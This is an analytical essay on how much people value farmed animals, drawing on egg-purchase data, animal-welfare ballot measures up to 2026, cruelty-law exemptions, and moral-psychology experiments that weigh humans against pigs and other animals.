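Lusk and Norwood have also run experiments with real payments. Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) describes how they gave recruits from different parts of the country a crash course in modern farming, then asked each of them privately, by computer, what they would pay for meat and eggs from happier animals. The recruits paid with money the researchers had given them.

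People may spend gift money more freely than their wages, and they may want to look kind. A crash course also makes them unlike ordinary shoppers, though that is an advantage for studying reflective values. Vukina and colleagues discuss a review by Lai and Yue, who compared experiments with estimates from shops' sales records. The two agreed for organic eggs, but people paid significantly less for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs in shops than in experiments. If gift money were the only problem, it should have inflated the organic figure too. Wanting to look kind explains the difference better, because few people feel judged over organic eggs.

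Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year, or 25 dozen, which is roughly what one laying hen produces. In 2018, switching to cage-free eggs would have cost one person an extra $1.37 a dozen at shop prices, or about $34 a year. Most Californians didn't pay this amount, which was roughly the price of keeping one hen out of a cage for a year.

The $34 is an upper limit on what shoppers would pay if they knowingly turned the better eggs down and a lower limit for those who bought them, so it isn't an average. Some buyers also thought the eggs were tastier or healthier, so what they paid doesn't purely measure concern for hens. A poor shopper may also care more than a rich one but pay less. Most importantly, willingness to pay measures what a hen's release is worth to people, and it includes the value to the hen only to the extent that people care about that value.

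### Which measures pass

Since 2008 voters have decided a number of proposals about farmed animals and animal products:

| Year | Place | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | California | Room for hens, pigs and calves to turn around (Proposition 2) | 63.5% |
| 2016 | Massachusetts | Ban on close confinement and on selling its products (Question 3) | about 78% |
| 2018 | California | Cage-free eggs and minimum floor space (Proposition 12) | about 62% |
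| 2022 | Switzerland | Organic-level standards for all livestock, including imports | about 37% |
| 2022 | Sioux Falls, South Dakota | Ban on new slaughterhouses | 48% |
| 2024 | Denver | Ban on selling fur | 42% |
| 2024 | Denver | Ban on slaughterhouses | 36% |
| 2024 | Sonoma County, California | Ban on large animal farms (Measure J) | about 15% |
| 2026 | Denver | Ban on foie gras | about 67% (provisional) |
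| 2026 | Washington, DC | Ban on foie gras | 73% (provisional) |

California voted twice because the first law disappointed its supporters. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, explains that state officials let farmers comply with Proposition 2 by giving hens more room inside their cages. Proposition 12 instead set minimum floor space (1 square foot for a hen, 24 for a breeding pig, 43 for a veal calf) and required cage-free housing for hens by 2022. Malone estimates that the first law had raised egg prices by $0.48 to $1.08 a dozen, or $12 to $27 a year for someone who eats 25 dozen. Support hardly fell between the two votes even though voters had paid these higher prices, but probably few of them had traced the increase to the law.

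Denver offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same group put three measures to voters there within two years. Voters rejected a slaughterhouse ban that would have closed one plant, which employs over 160 people and kills nearly half a million lambs a year, according to Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309*. They approved a foie gras ban, with an early yes vote of 66.55%, according to Scott-Reid's *Denver and D.C. Have Voted to Ban Foie Gras* (2026). That ban affects up to 15 restaurants, by the campaigners' estimate in Denverite's *Can activists ban foie gras in Denver?* (2025), and no farm in the city force-feeds birds. Washington, where voters also approved a ban, has no foie gras producers either, according to The Korea Times' *Voters in US capital say 'oui' to foie gras ban* (2026).

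The Sonoma measure would have hurt voters' neighbours. CBS News' *Sonoma County's Measure J ban on large animal farms* reports that it would have closed or shrunk about 21 farms, many of them old family businesses, and that both political parties in the county opposed it. Dayna Ghirardelli, who runs the county's Farm Bureau, a farmers' association, told KQED that the result was a message of support for local farms. She may well be right about many of the voters. Berkeley, which had no factory farms to close, passed a similar ban that month.

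So measures tend to pass when they leave people's usual food on the shelves and don't put anyone they know out of work. But California had a large egg industry in 2008 and still voted for Proposition 2, and Denver's proposed ban on selling fur failed even though fur is a luxury most people there could do without. The Swiss proposal would have left meat in the shops and given farmers decades to adapt, but it would have made almost all animal products more expensive. Swiss law was also already stricter than most, so a voter there could care about hens and still think the government had done enough.

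Campaign money may explain some of the failures. In Denver in 2024, supporters raised $352,045 and opponents raised more than $2 million. The Sonoma campaigners say their opponents outspent them eight to one. But donors give most to fight the measures that threaten them most, so we can't easily separate the effect of the money from that of the threat.

Wildlife measures suggest that voters also prefer to keep the law as it is. Axios' *Election results* (2024) reports that 45% of Colorado voters, less than a majority, supported a ban on hunting mountain lions. Two years later, the state's voters rejected a constitutional amendment protecting hunting and fishing, according to early results in Humane World for Animals' *Animals on track to win at the polls in Colorado*.

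A vote on a single measure also can't show whether animals matter to voters who are weighing other issues too. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Americans chose between hypothetical candidates who differed in several ways, including their food policy. Of eight food proposals, only tighter regulation to reduce the number of animals on factory farms did better than promising no change. Other things equal, a candidate proposing it could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, and 55% among conservatives. Candidates who wanted to remove limits on farm size or give meat companies larger subsidies got about 40%.

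In the same experiment, candidates who wanted public investment in meat grown from cells got 45%, and those who would ban it got 54%. Cell-grown meat could spare far more animals than a rule about farm size. Apparently many voters want farms to treat animals better but don't want to replace them. No real candidate had to defend these positions against a hostile farm lobby, so the 61% is probably too high.

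### What cruelty laws leave out

In much of the United States, a farmer may legally keep a pregnant sow for months in a crate too narrow to turn around in, while a man who kept his dog that way could go to prison. Most state cruelty laws exempt customary or accepted farming practices, so in effect a practice becomes lawful once enough farmers adopt it. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food, and the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens or turkeys.

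In 2026 campaigners in Oregon tried to repeal their state's exemptions, including those for hunters, anglers and ranchers. KLCC's *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn't make November ballot* (2026) reports that Initiative Petition 28 would have exposed anyone who harmed, killed or bred a vertebrate to possible prosecution. It gathered 104,262 valid signatures but needed 117,173 to reach the ballot. Leaders of both parties and the farming industry opposed it. According to Shumway's *Oregon initiative that would have banned most killing of animals* (2026), so did Oregon's recognised tribes, who have treaty rights to hunt and fish. Even its strongest supporters said it had no chance of passing.

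Californians voted to override an exemption when the question was about cages, which suggests that the exemptions don't simply reflect indifference to farm animals. The Oregon petition isn't evidence that people approve of cages, because it also covered other practices, such as fishing. A voter who hated sow crates but liked fishing would have had to oppose it. The public probably does want some exemption, since most people want to eat meat and a cruelty law without one would forbid slaughter.

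The public is less likely to want an exemption from cruelty law as broad as the current one. SAN's *Proposal to criminalize hunting and fishing clears major hurdle* quotes a statement in which Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, opposed criminalising "standard agricultural practices" and promised to keep championing strong animal welfare protections. When pollsters describe the standard practices one at a time, most Americans call them unacceptable. Few people have heard of the exemptions, and those who assume that cruelty law already covers hens have no reason to write to their representatives about it.

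A pig farmer knows what the law allows and may choose his representative on that basis alone. Politicians can therefore lose very few votes by siding with producers against a majority that cares only mildly. Producer influence and public ignorance probably explain most of why the exemptions are so broad, but they could not if many voters cared about hens as much as farmers care about their farms. Vukina and colleagues cite a count of 11 states that had adopted at least one bill or ballot initiative on farm animal welfare by 2022.

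### How far shopping reveals what people value

If behaviour reveals true values, then people who buy caged eggs don't much mind the cages, whatever they say or vote for. The usual reply is that they buy them out of weakness of will. Anna, for example, plans on Sunday to buy the better eggs but doesn't on Friday. She might then vote for a ban to stop herself from giving in later. This may happen in supermarkets, but it can't explain the cookie experiment. People there voted minutes after shopping, and a successful ban took effect at once, so they had no later temptation to guard against.

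The other reply is that Anna faces a collective-action problem and can't fix egg farming alone. This is true, but if one shopper switches to cage-free eggs, on average about one hen a year lives outside a cage, even if nobody else switches. Cleaning up a polluted river, by contrast, requires nearly everybody to stop polluting it. (One carton may not change a shop's order, but occasionally it will change the order by a whole case, so the average effect is about the same.) With a ban, Anna's $34 a year helps to release tens of millions of hens instead of one. It makes sense to support the ban while still buying eggs from caged hens, but someone who does so knowingly values the release of a single hen at less than $34 a year.

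A law can still be justified when each person would pay only a little for it. If 20 million Californians would each give one cent a year to keep a particular hen out of a cage, her release is worth $200,000 a year to them collectively, even though none of them would pay $34 for it individually. An economist could recommend the ban on these grounds without assuming that anyone cares more than slightly.

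The $34 ceiling applies only to people who know what they are buying. Most Americans say they usually buy from humane farms already, and those who believe this about their eggs have not knowingly turned down the chance to release a hen.

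## How much animals count against humans in experiments

When Anna buys the cheaper eggs, her choice depends on her budget, her habits and her beliefs about farms, as well as on how much hens matter to her. Psychologists can remove most of the other influences by asking what it would be right to do in an imaginary emergency where either people or animals must be harmed.

Researchers usually use *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which harming a few individuals is the only way to save more. In the most famous one, a train is heading for five people trapped on the track, and the only way to save them is to push another person off a bridge into its path. Most people say that pushing is wrong. They accept a *deontological constraint*, a moral rule against harming some individuals even to prevent more harm to others.

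Until recently, philosophers had mostly guessed whether people object to killing one animal to save several. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five, and Shelly Kagan suspected that most people would comfortably say the same about rabbits. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) put questions of this kind to 4,662 people in ten studies and found that they were less comfortable with such trade-offs than Kagan expected.

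### Killing ten to save a hundred

In the largest of these studies, 905 Americans read about a new virus that was about to kill 100 individuals. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals, who would die as a result. Some participants read that everyone involved was human, and others read the same story about pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs. They then rated killing the ten from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), with 4 meaning neither.

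The average was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs, with the other animals in between. About 65% said it is never right to kill ten humans, no matter how many other humans it would save, but only 25% said the same about pigs.

These scores measure how strongly people think members of each species should be protected from being sacrificed to benefit others. They don't measure how much a pig counts against a human, because the victims and beneficiaries always belonged to the same species. Someone who gave a pig a thousandth of a human's weight would still value 100 pigs ten times as much as ten pigs.

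Participants who thought saving some number of lives would justify the killing also said how many. The median answer was 100 for humans and between 45 and 50 for each kind of animal. A person who simply counted lives would have said 11. So even for pigs, a typical member of this group wanted about five lives saved for each one taken. The exact figures are not very reliable, though, because the story had just mentioned 100, and people asked for a number tend to stay near one they have just read.

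Another study gave 400 people the train dilemma, with either humans or zebras on the track. Flipping a switch to send the train towards one zebra and save five got an average score of 5.03, while pushing one zebra off a bridge to save five got 3.95. For humans the scores were 4.19 and 2.86. Pushing and switching kill the same number, so someone who thought only about outcomes would rate them equally. People marked pushing down nearly as much for zebras as for humans, which is a good sign that they apply something like a constraint to animals too. The score for pushing a zebra also counts against Kagan's guess about rabbits, since it was almost exactly "neither right nor wrong".

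To test whether people are just reluctant to destroy anything, Caviola and colleagues asked 557 people about sacrificing ten to save 100 when the ten were humans, animals (dogs and pigs) or objects (paintings and chairs). Average support for the sacrifice, out of 7, was 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects. They suggest that some people apply very weak constraints even to objects, but allow that noise may explain part of the gap between the objects' score and 7. For chairs, noise seems the likelier explanation. Animals scored more than a point below objects, which is better evidence of a constraint against harming them than the fact that they scored below 7.

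The same people were asked whether it is acceptable to kill a pig, or to destroy a chair, simply because one strongly wants to. On average they disagreed about the pig (3.16 on a scale from 1 to 7) and agreed about the chair (4.95). Wanting bacon looks like a strong personal preference, and hardly anyone needs it. Most of these people presumably eat pork, so either they don't think of eating meat as killing for a preference or they don't apply the principle to what they eat.

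### Which moral theory fits the answers

The political philosopher Robert Nozick summed up one possible view as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he didn't fully endorse it. On this view, we may sacrifice some animals whenever doing so does more good overall, but humans have rights that we may not override for that reason. The view seems to fit much of ordinary practice. For example, most people accept well-run zoos but would be horrified by one that kept humans, however happy the humans were.

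The dilemmas make it possible to compare Nozick's slogan with its rivals, since each has something to say about when killing a few to save more is permissible:

| View | Humans to save humans | Animals to save the same kind of animal | Animals to save humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kant's view: only humans matter for their own sake | No | Yes | Yes |
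| Nozick's slogan | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same constraints for every species | No | No | No |
| A ranking of species, with equally strong constraints within each | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted constraints: weaker for beings of lower moral status | Only for a very large benefit | For a smaller benefit | Yes |

Kant's view and Nozick's slogan imply the same answers in all three columns, so we can't use these dilemmas to distinguish between them. We would need a case like the automated farm, where nobody's character is at stake. Caviola and colleagues reject Kant's view because people value animals to some extent, but add in passing that people might value them for instrumental reasons.

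Kahane and Caviola think weighted constraints fit the answers best. People are far more willing to sacrifice pigs for pigs than humans for humans, which rules out both the views that treat all species alike and the view that constraints are equally strong within each species. They also object to Nozick's slogan, because people are more reluctant to sacrifice animals than objects and protect some animals more than others.

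The data support a large difference between humans and animals, but give little support for a ranking among animals. In the vaccine study, pandas (4.33) and dogs (4.35) got slightly more protection than pigs (4.85), but there were no other clear differences between animals. The order also depends on the question. More people said it is never right to sacrifice squirrels (39%) than said so about dogs (36%), although squirrels had the more permissive average score.

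People may be more willing to sacrifice pigs than humans because they mind killing pigs less, or because they pay more attention to the number of lives saved when only pigs are involved. A technique called *process dissociation* is meant to separate these explanations. Each participant judged ten dilemmas, either all about humans or all about pigs. In half of them, killing saved more lives than it took. In the other half, it took more lives than it saved but brought the killer some selfish gain, such as money.

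In the method's model, a person judges by outcomes with probability *U* and, when she doesn't, condemns the killing out of aversion to harm with probability *D*. If killing costs lives on balance, she can condemn it for either reason, so the probability that she does is *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. If killing saves lives on balance, she can condemn it only out of aversion to harm, so the probability is (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *U*, which we can then use to calculate *D*.

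For humans, the average ratings correspond to probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.65, which make *U* about 0.24 and *D* about 0.85. For pigs, they correspond to about 0.71 and 0.38, which make *U* about 0.33 and *D* about 0.57. People were much less averse to harming pigs than to harming humans, but their aversion was still far above the near-zero level that Nozick's slogan implies.

Kahane and Caviola also correctly report that concern for outcomes did not differ significantly between humans and pigs, but only 113 people took part, and the difference was close to significance (p = 0.07) in the direction Nozick's slogan predicts. People may be more willing to add up the value of pigs than the value of humans. In the study with the chairs and paintings, participants firmly rejected the statement that one human is less valuable than two (2.35 out of 7) but slightly agreed with it about pigs (4.48).

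An average can also conceal a mixture of different views. Suppose three quarters of people follow Nozick's slogan and rate the sacrifice of ten pigs at 6, since few people choose the end of a scale, while the other quarter think it absolutely wrong and rate it at 1. The average would be 4.75, very close to the real figure, even though nobody in the sample held weighted constraints. The zebra case counts against this extreme version, because followers of the slogan shouldn't have minded pushing. But Kahane and Caviola concede that some participants were more absolutist than their theory and others more utilitarian, and that it can't be said to capture the intuitions of even the vast majority. Weighted constraints are the best single summary of the participants' views as a group, although individual participants disagree.

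### Pigs against people

To learn how people rank animals against humans, we need cases that put them on opposite sides. Caviola and colleagues asked 142 Americans about killing ten individuals to save 100, with humans or pigs in either role:

| Kill ten... | Called it right | Said no number saved could make it right |
|---|---|---|
| humans to save pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| humans to save humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
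| pigs to save pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| pigs to save humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

A good part of the 83.8% reflects unwillingness to kill humans, whoever would be saved. Nearly half of the sample would not kill ten humans to save any number of other humans, and presumably most of these people gave the same answer about pigs. Only the remaining 37% or so of the sample refused because the beneficiaries were pigs. These people would kill ten humans to save enough other humans, but no number of pigs would be enough.

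In the last row, 14.8% said that nothing could justify killing ten pigs, not even saving the whole human race. That is about 21 people in a sample of 142, far more than the expected number of vegetarians, so most of them presumably eat meat, and some probably eat pork. They may have answered carelessly, or imagined doing the killing themselves. Either way, people who answer "never" in a questionnaire don't always mean it, and the same caution applies to those who said it about killing humans.

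It made surprisingly little difference who benefited when pigs were killed. On a scale from 1 to 7, killing pigs scored 5.04 when it saved pigs and 5.78 when it saved humans. Killing humans scored 1.83 when it saved pigs and 4.12 when it saved humans. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the constraint against killing no longer holds once the benefit passes a threshold. The threshold for killing pigs is low enough that saving 100 lives of either kind passes it. The threshold for killing humans is high, so it matters much more whose lives are saved.

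All of these participants were American. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in moral dilemmas. Kahane and Caviola cite it as confirming that most people everywhere overwhelmingly accept sacrificing animals to save human lives. This partly answers the worry that polls from a few rich countries are weak evidence about human values. But nearly every view in the table of theories, including utilitarianism, permits that sacrifice, so the result shows that people put humans first in an emergency but not how much less weight they give animals.

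*Moral anthropocentrism* is the view that humans may, or must, be put first when human and animal interests conflict. It applies to both helping and harming, but choices about helping are simpler to interpret because they don't require anyone to overcome a constraint on killing. Kahane and Caviola report a study in which 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals, described as equally effective at reducing suffering. On average, they gave $68 to the human charity and $32 to the animal charity.

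The size of a donor's gift to the animals doesn't reveal how much weight she gives them, so this result shouldn't be read as a rate of roughly two to one. Suppose Anna wants her $100 to do as much good as possible. Because the charities are equally effective, she should give all $100 to the humans whether she counts animal suffering at 90% or 1% of similar human suffering. Someone who divides the money is following some other rule, such as giving everyone something.

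The split shows that people who put humans first are sometimes willing to help animals before every human need is met. It probably overstates their generosity to animals, since the study offered only two options and one was an animal charity. When Americans choose their own charities, they give animals a far smaller share.

### Pain and death

Nearly all the dilemmas so far have been about killing, while the question here is about suffering.

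One of Caviola and colleagues' studies did involve pain without death. The participants were 200 students on the Oxford campus. Some heard about a plan for painful experiments on 50 young pigs. The experiments would do no lasting harm and would lead to a medicine for thousands of sick pigs. The rest heard the same story about human infants. An advocacy group wanted to stop the experiments, and participants could help it by writing arguments or by giving up some of their £3 fee. They didn't know that the plan and the group were fictional.

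Those who heard about infants gave an average of 52 pence, and 38% of them wrote down arguments against the research. Those who heard about pigs gave an average of 21 pence, and 19% wrote down arguments. So when opposing the research took a little time or money, people did about twice as much for the infants. Some of those who heard about pigs still objected, even though other pigs stood to benefit.

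The Oxford students also rated how justified the research was, again from 1 to 7, averaging 4.34 for infants and 5.39 for pigs. This difference is about half the two-point difference between humans and pigs in the vaccine study, perhaps because people distinguish less between species when the harm is pain. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the vaccine study surveyed ordinary Americans and described research that would help 100 by harming ten, a much worse ratio than helping thousands by hurting 50.

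Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared pain and death in three studies with 472 participants. They asked 149 Americans and Canadians to imagine one person who shoots random victims for fun, killing them instantly and painlessly, and another who captures victims, tortures them for a short time and lets them go. Participants rated which was worse on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). On average, they judged torture worse when the victims were animals (3.00) and killing worse when the victims were people (4.53).

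The reversal did not appear in the next study, in which 161 students at the University of Warwick judged 11 kinds of animal and 11 kinds of people. They thought torture was worse than killing for every animal, from the orangutan to the ant. They also thought torture was worse for the human victims on average, but by only about half as much. They had no clear preference when the victim was an accountant, a chief executive, a doctor or a teacher. Their answers for a baby, a child or a person with a severe mental disability were more like their answers for animals. We can safely conclude that people give death more weight relative to pain when the victim is human, but it is unclear whether they consider death worse.

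Pollsters who asked about farms found a similar pattern: people minded confinement slightly more than slaughter. Common attitudes to euthanasia also fit, since many people who would have a suffering dog put down as a kindness oppose euthanasia for a person who asks for it.

If people care much more about animals' pain than about their lives, experiments on killing will make them seem more indifferent to animal suffering than they are. The third study, of another 163 Warwick students, gives some direct evidence of this. Each student compared pairs of victims drawn from a person and six kinds of animal, judging either only killings or only torture. They also rated how much each victim could feel. Students judged killing worse when the victim was human, even after accounting for how much they thought each victim could feel. Myers and colleagues detected no such effect for torture.

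This finding suggests, but does not establish, that the students gave similar weight to similar suffering whatever the species, as Singer says they should. The measure of feeling covered guilt, compassion and empathy as well as pain, and people attribute guilt and compassion mainly to humans. Adjusting for it may therefore have removed some of the preference for humans that the study was meant to detect. The students also compared the animals with only one kind of human. Without the adjustment, they condemned torturing a person more than torturing a cow.

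People's reactions to torture for amusement also reflect more than concern about suffering. In the third study, people wanted to punish the torturer of a human more harshly than the killer, although they thought the killing was worse. Myers and colleagues suggest that torture seems to reveal more about a person's character. If so, some of the condemnation is aimed at the sadist, and Kant could have shared it without granting the animal any moral status. Farms can cause as much pain as a sadist, but they don't confine hens for fun, so these studies may overstate how much people mind the suffering that farms cause.

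### Why there is no single exchange rate

The experiments don't produce a number such as "one human counts as much as 50 pigs", partly because people's answers change so much with the wording and layout of the question.

The vaccine study and the one that set humans against pigs both asked about killing ten to save 100 of the same species. In the vaccine study, each person read a full story about one species, and killing humans scored 2.85 and killing pigs 4.85. In the other, people saw short versions of all the cases together, and the scores were 4.12 and 5.04. The difference was therefore smaller in the second study (0.92, compared with 2.00), and fewer people said it is never right to sacrifice humans (46.5%, compared with 65%). People may try harder to be consistent when they see the cases side by side. Caviola and colleagues add that the short version didn't make clear that the ten would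 otherwise have survived.

Even within one survey, animals can end up almost anywhere. Participants in the study with the chairs and paintings answered several other questions about people, pigs and chairs, and placed animals in general on a slider running from objects to humans. The last column below works out how far animals are along the way from objects (0) to humans (100) on each question:

| Question | Humans | Animals | Objects | Position of animals |
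|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to own one? | 1.43 | 5.76 | 6.47 | 14 |
| Is one less valuable than two? | 2.35 | 4.48 | 5.36 | 29 |
| Can another easily replace it? | 1.75 | 4.46 | 5.98 | 36 |
| Is it right to sacrifice ten to save 100? | 3.28 | 4.70 | 5.83 | 44 |
| Is it acceptable to kill or destroy one because you want to? | 1.56 | 3.16 | 4.95 | 53 |
| Where do animals belong on the slider? | +50 | +24 | −50 | 74 |

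When asked directly about moral value, people place animals much closer to humans than to objects, but they treat pigs much like chairs when asked about ownership. Both answers are probably sincere. Ownership is a legal custom that few people have questioned, and their views on it may have little to do with how bad they think it is when a pig suffers.

People also choose differently when they believe the choice is real. Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets with two cages of mice connected to a shock machine. Five mice would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button that sent it to a single mouse instead. Of the people who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those who had the cages in front of them pressed it.

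Choices about helping and choices about harming would imply different weights for animals' pain even if everyone answered without error. Suppose Anna can give a painkiller to either one person or a group of hens with equally painful burns, and she would choose the hens only if there were more than 50. We could infer that she gives a hen's pain a fiftieth of the weight of a person's. Now suppose she would refuse to burn one person to spare 5,000 hens the same burn. If we ignored constraints, we would infer that she gives a hen's pain less than a five-thousandth of the weight. Her choices are consistent because she accepts a strong constraint against hurting people, which affects only the second choice.

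It would be wrong to compare the figures in this field as if they were estimates of one quantity, because they come from different kinds of choices. The charity study, which has been read as two to one, is about dividing money to relieve suffering. Kahane and Caviola also report that 61% of adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, which suggests a rate above 100 to one, but that choice is about whom to rescue from death. The refusal to kill ten humans for any number of pigs suggests no finite rate, but that choice is about whom to kill.

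A single figure for the public would also depend on which average is used. Among people who named a number of human lives that would justify killing ten, the median was 100, but the mean was 201, even after the researchers limited the effect of the most extreme answers. Both figures exclude the 65% who named no number. If they are included, the median answer is that no number is enough, and a mean can't be calculated.

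A better survey would ask about relieving pain. It could describe a person and a group of pigs with the same burns, say that the pain would last equally long, and ask how many pigs there would have to be before the painkiller should go to them. It would need to offer "no number" as an answer, and ask those who chose it whether they would also let a million pigs burn to spare one person a mild headache. Some would surely say yes, and they have no rate at which they would trade human suffering against pig suffering. Others would change their minds, and their next answers would show how much weight they give animal suffering better than their original refusal did.

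## Why people put humans first

Whether people would still put humans first if they knew more depends partly on why they do it now. If Anna ranks people above hens because she thinks hens barely feel pain, a biologist might change her mind. If she does it simply because hens aren't human, learning more about them is unlikely to make much difference.

Caviola et al. (2020) tested several possible reasons with their vaccine dilemma, in which killing ten individuals saves 100 of the same kind. They changed what participants knew about those individuals and compared the ratings, from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right).

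### Intelligence

Humans can talk, plan years ahead and give reasons for what they do, and many philosophers think such abilities raise a being's moral status. If most people put humans first only because of these abilities, we would expect them to give no special protection to humans who lack them.

In one study, 233 Americans read about either chimpanzees or humans with severe cognitive impairments. The chimpanzees could communicate, form relationships and make limited plans, and the humans were less intelligent than that. Killing ten scored 4.43 for the chimpanzees and 3.47 for the humans. So participants protected the humans more, even though they rated the chimpanzees as considerably more capable. (Kahane and Caviola give a much wider gap in their later review, but their figures don't match the original ones.)

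Intelligence may still explain part of the priority people give humans. The gap was 0.96 in this study, where the humans were the less intelligent group, compared with 1.50 between chimpanzees and ordinary humans in the first vaccine study. That is about a third smaller, though the two studies had different participants.

To vary intelligence without varying species, Caviola et al. also invented an alien species, the Atlans. Some of the 625 participants read that Atlans had language, culture and long-term plans, and others read that they acted purely on instinct. Killing ten Atlans scored about 3.9 when they were described as intelligent and 4.4 when they were described as acting on instinct. Intelligence did affect the scores, but the difference was only a quarter of the two-point difference between humans and pigs.

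In the chimpanzee study, participants who most strongly ranked humans above animals also tended to rate the impaired humans as more intelligent, although everyone who rated these humans had read the same description. Some people may credit humans with intelligence because they already rank them highly, in which case we can't trust them when they say intelligence is their reason for the ranking.

### The capacity to suffer

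Caviola et al. tested whether people put humans first because they think humans suffer more. Some participants read about puppies that were usually very happy but felt extremely strong pain when hurt. Others read about patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. Killing ten puppies scored 3.80, and killing ten patients scored 3.10.

The participants also rated how unpleasant they would find it to do the harm themselves. They were more averse to harming the puppies (7.73 out of 9) than the patients (6.91), yet they thought killing the patients was more wrong, so squeamishness can't explain the result either.

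This doesn't quite prove that species alone made the difference. Participants rated the patients' capacity to suffer at 3.32, on a scale where 1 meant none, so some evidently didn't believe what they had read. Someone might also protect a patient for the sake of her family, or because she once had wishes about what should happen to her, rather than because she is human. The gap of 0.70 is less than half the gap between ordinary humans and ordinary dogs in the first study, so beliefs about suffering, or the appeal of puppies, may explain much of the difference.

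The dilemma is also a poor test of concern about suffering, because the ten and the 100 are always alike, so a greater capacity to feel counts on both sides. This may be why people's answers did not depend on whether the Atlans could feel pain.

More importantly, these studies are about killing. Myers and colleagues found that species mattered less in judgments about suffering, once they accounted for the kind of mind people attributed to each victim. People may therefore have different reasons for putting humans first in decisions about killing and in decisions about suffering.

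### Loyalty to humans

People might protect humans more because they feel closer to them. Caviola et al. asked 301 Americans to imagine sacrificing one of their brothers to save five others, or doing the same with distant strangers, their own dogs or unfamiliar dogs. Participants felt much closer to their own dogs (7.45 out of 9) than to the strangers (2.67). But they were more willing to sacrifice one of their dogs (4.22) than one of the strangers (3.04), and closeness had no significant effect on willingness. As with suffering, however, closeness was the same for the victim and those saved, so its effects may have cancelled out.

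Species itself is the remaining explanation. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested for its influence in six studies with 2,217 people and concluded that it plays a central role in why people put humans first. Participants thought mental capacity mattered more for animals than for humans. On that view, a chimpanzee might deserve more protection than a mouse because it is more intelligent, but a professor deserves little or no more than anyone else. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this double standard is a form of speciesism.

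When asked about other species, many participants said that all individuals should put their own species first. This makes putting humans first look like a parent's loyalty. A father can save his own daughter first without thinking that she matters more than other children. Similarly, someone could think that a pig's pain is as bad as a human's but that humans have a special reason to attend to each other's pain. Other participants seemed to think that humans are simply more valuable.

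The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans by imagining that intelligent but disgusting aliens invade Earth and threaten to exterminate us. People would call on each other to stand up for humanity, and Williams thought this would be a genuine ethical appeal. Hopster replies that having the idea of group loyalty doesn't make it a good idea. That is a fair objection, but humans could deeply value this loyalty even if it is mistaken.

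Even people who think loyalty to our own species justifies putting humans first need a further argument to defend keeping animals in cages. A father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, but he may not lock up the stranger's child to make his own child's food cheaper.

### Is it like racism?

Psychologists use a six-item questionnaire called the Speciesism Scale to measure how strongly a person ranks humans above animals. It asks, for example, whether animals always count for less than humans and whether we may treat animals however we like.

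Kahane and Caviola report that in a study of 257 people, speciesist views correlated with racist attitudes (0.32), sexist attitudes (0.41) and *social dominance orientation* (0.42), the tendency to believe that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. They conclude that strong forms of putting humans first have a psychological basis like that of familiar prejudices.

These correlations are moderate, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If scores for sexism and speciesism both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, the share of people with above-average sexism who are also above average in speciesism is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a correlation of 0.41, this is about 63%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. More than a third of the people who are more sexist than average would therefore be less speciesist than average.

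Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the two attitudes are equally unjustified. Distrustful people may be more likely than others to believe both that the moon landings were faked, which is false, and that tobacco companies hid the dangers of smoking, which is true. Similarly, a taste for hierarchy could incline people both to racism, which is indefensible, and to a view about animals that might have good arguments behind it.

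The scale also doesn't measure people's reasons. Someone who thinks animals always count for less because animals are less intelligent gets the same score on that item as someone who thinks so because animals aren't human, though only the second is a speciesist in the strict sense. This limits what the scale can explain. In the first vaccine study, people with higher scores were less averse to harming animals (a correlation of −0.48). But explaining this by their speciesism comes close to saying that they mind harming animals less because they think animals matter less.

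### What young children say

If putting humans first were a fixed part of human nature, we might expect young children to do it. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks et al. (2021) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9, and 222 adults, which of two sinking boats they would save. The boats held different numbers of people, dogs or pigs, and both groups could also say that they couldn't decide.

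Faced with one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the human. (The paper's abstract says that "almost all adults" did so, which overstates the result.) The children weren't necessarily treating dogs as equals, since someone who thought a dog mattered a fiftieth as much as a human would also save the 100 dogs. The choices between one human and one animal are a better test of equality:

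| Saved | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The human, not the dog | 35% | 85% |
| The dog, not the human | 28% | 8% |
| The human, not the pig | 57% | 93% |
| The pig, not the human | 18% | 3% |

Many of the children couldn't decide. On a combined score where 0 means no preference and about 15 means always choosing humans, the children averaged 0.2 when humans were compared with dogs and 4.6 when they were compared with pigs. The adults averaged 9.9 and 12.3. So the children put humans before pigs, but much less strongly than the adults did.

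The pattern remained when Wilks et al. left out children who seemed simply to pick the larger number, such as those who saved ten plates instead of a person. Wilks et al. also asked 61 other children what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do, to check that children weren't just saying which animals they liked. The answers were similar.

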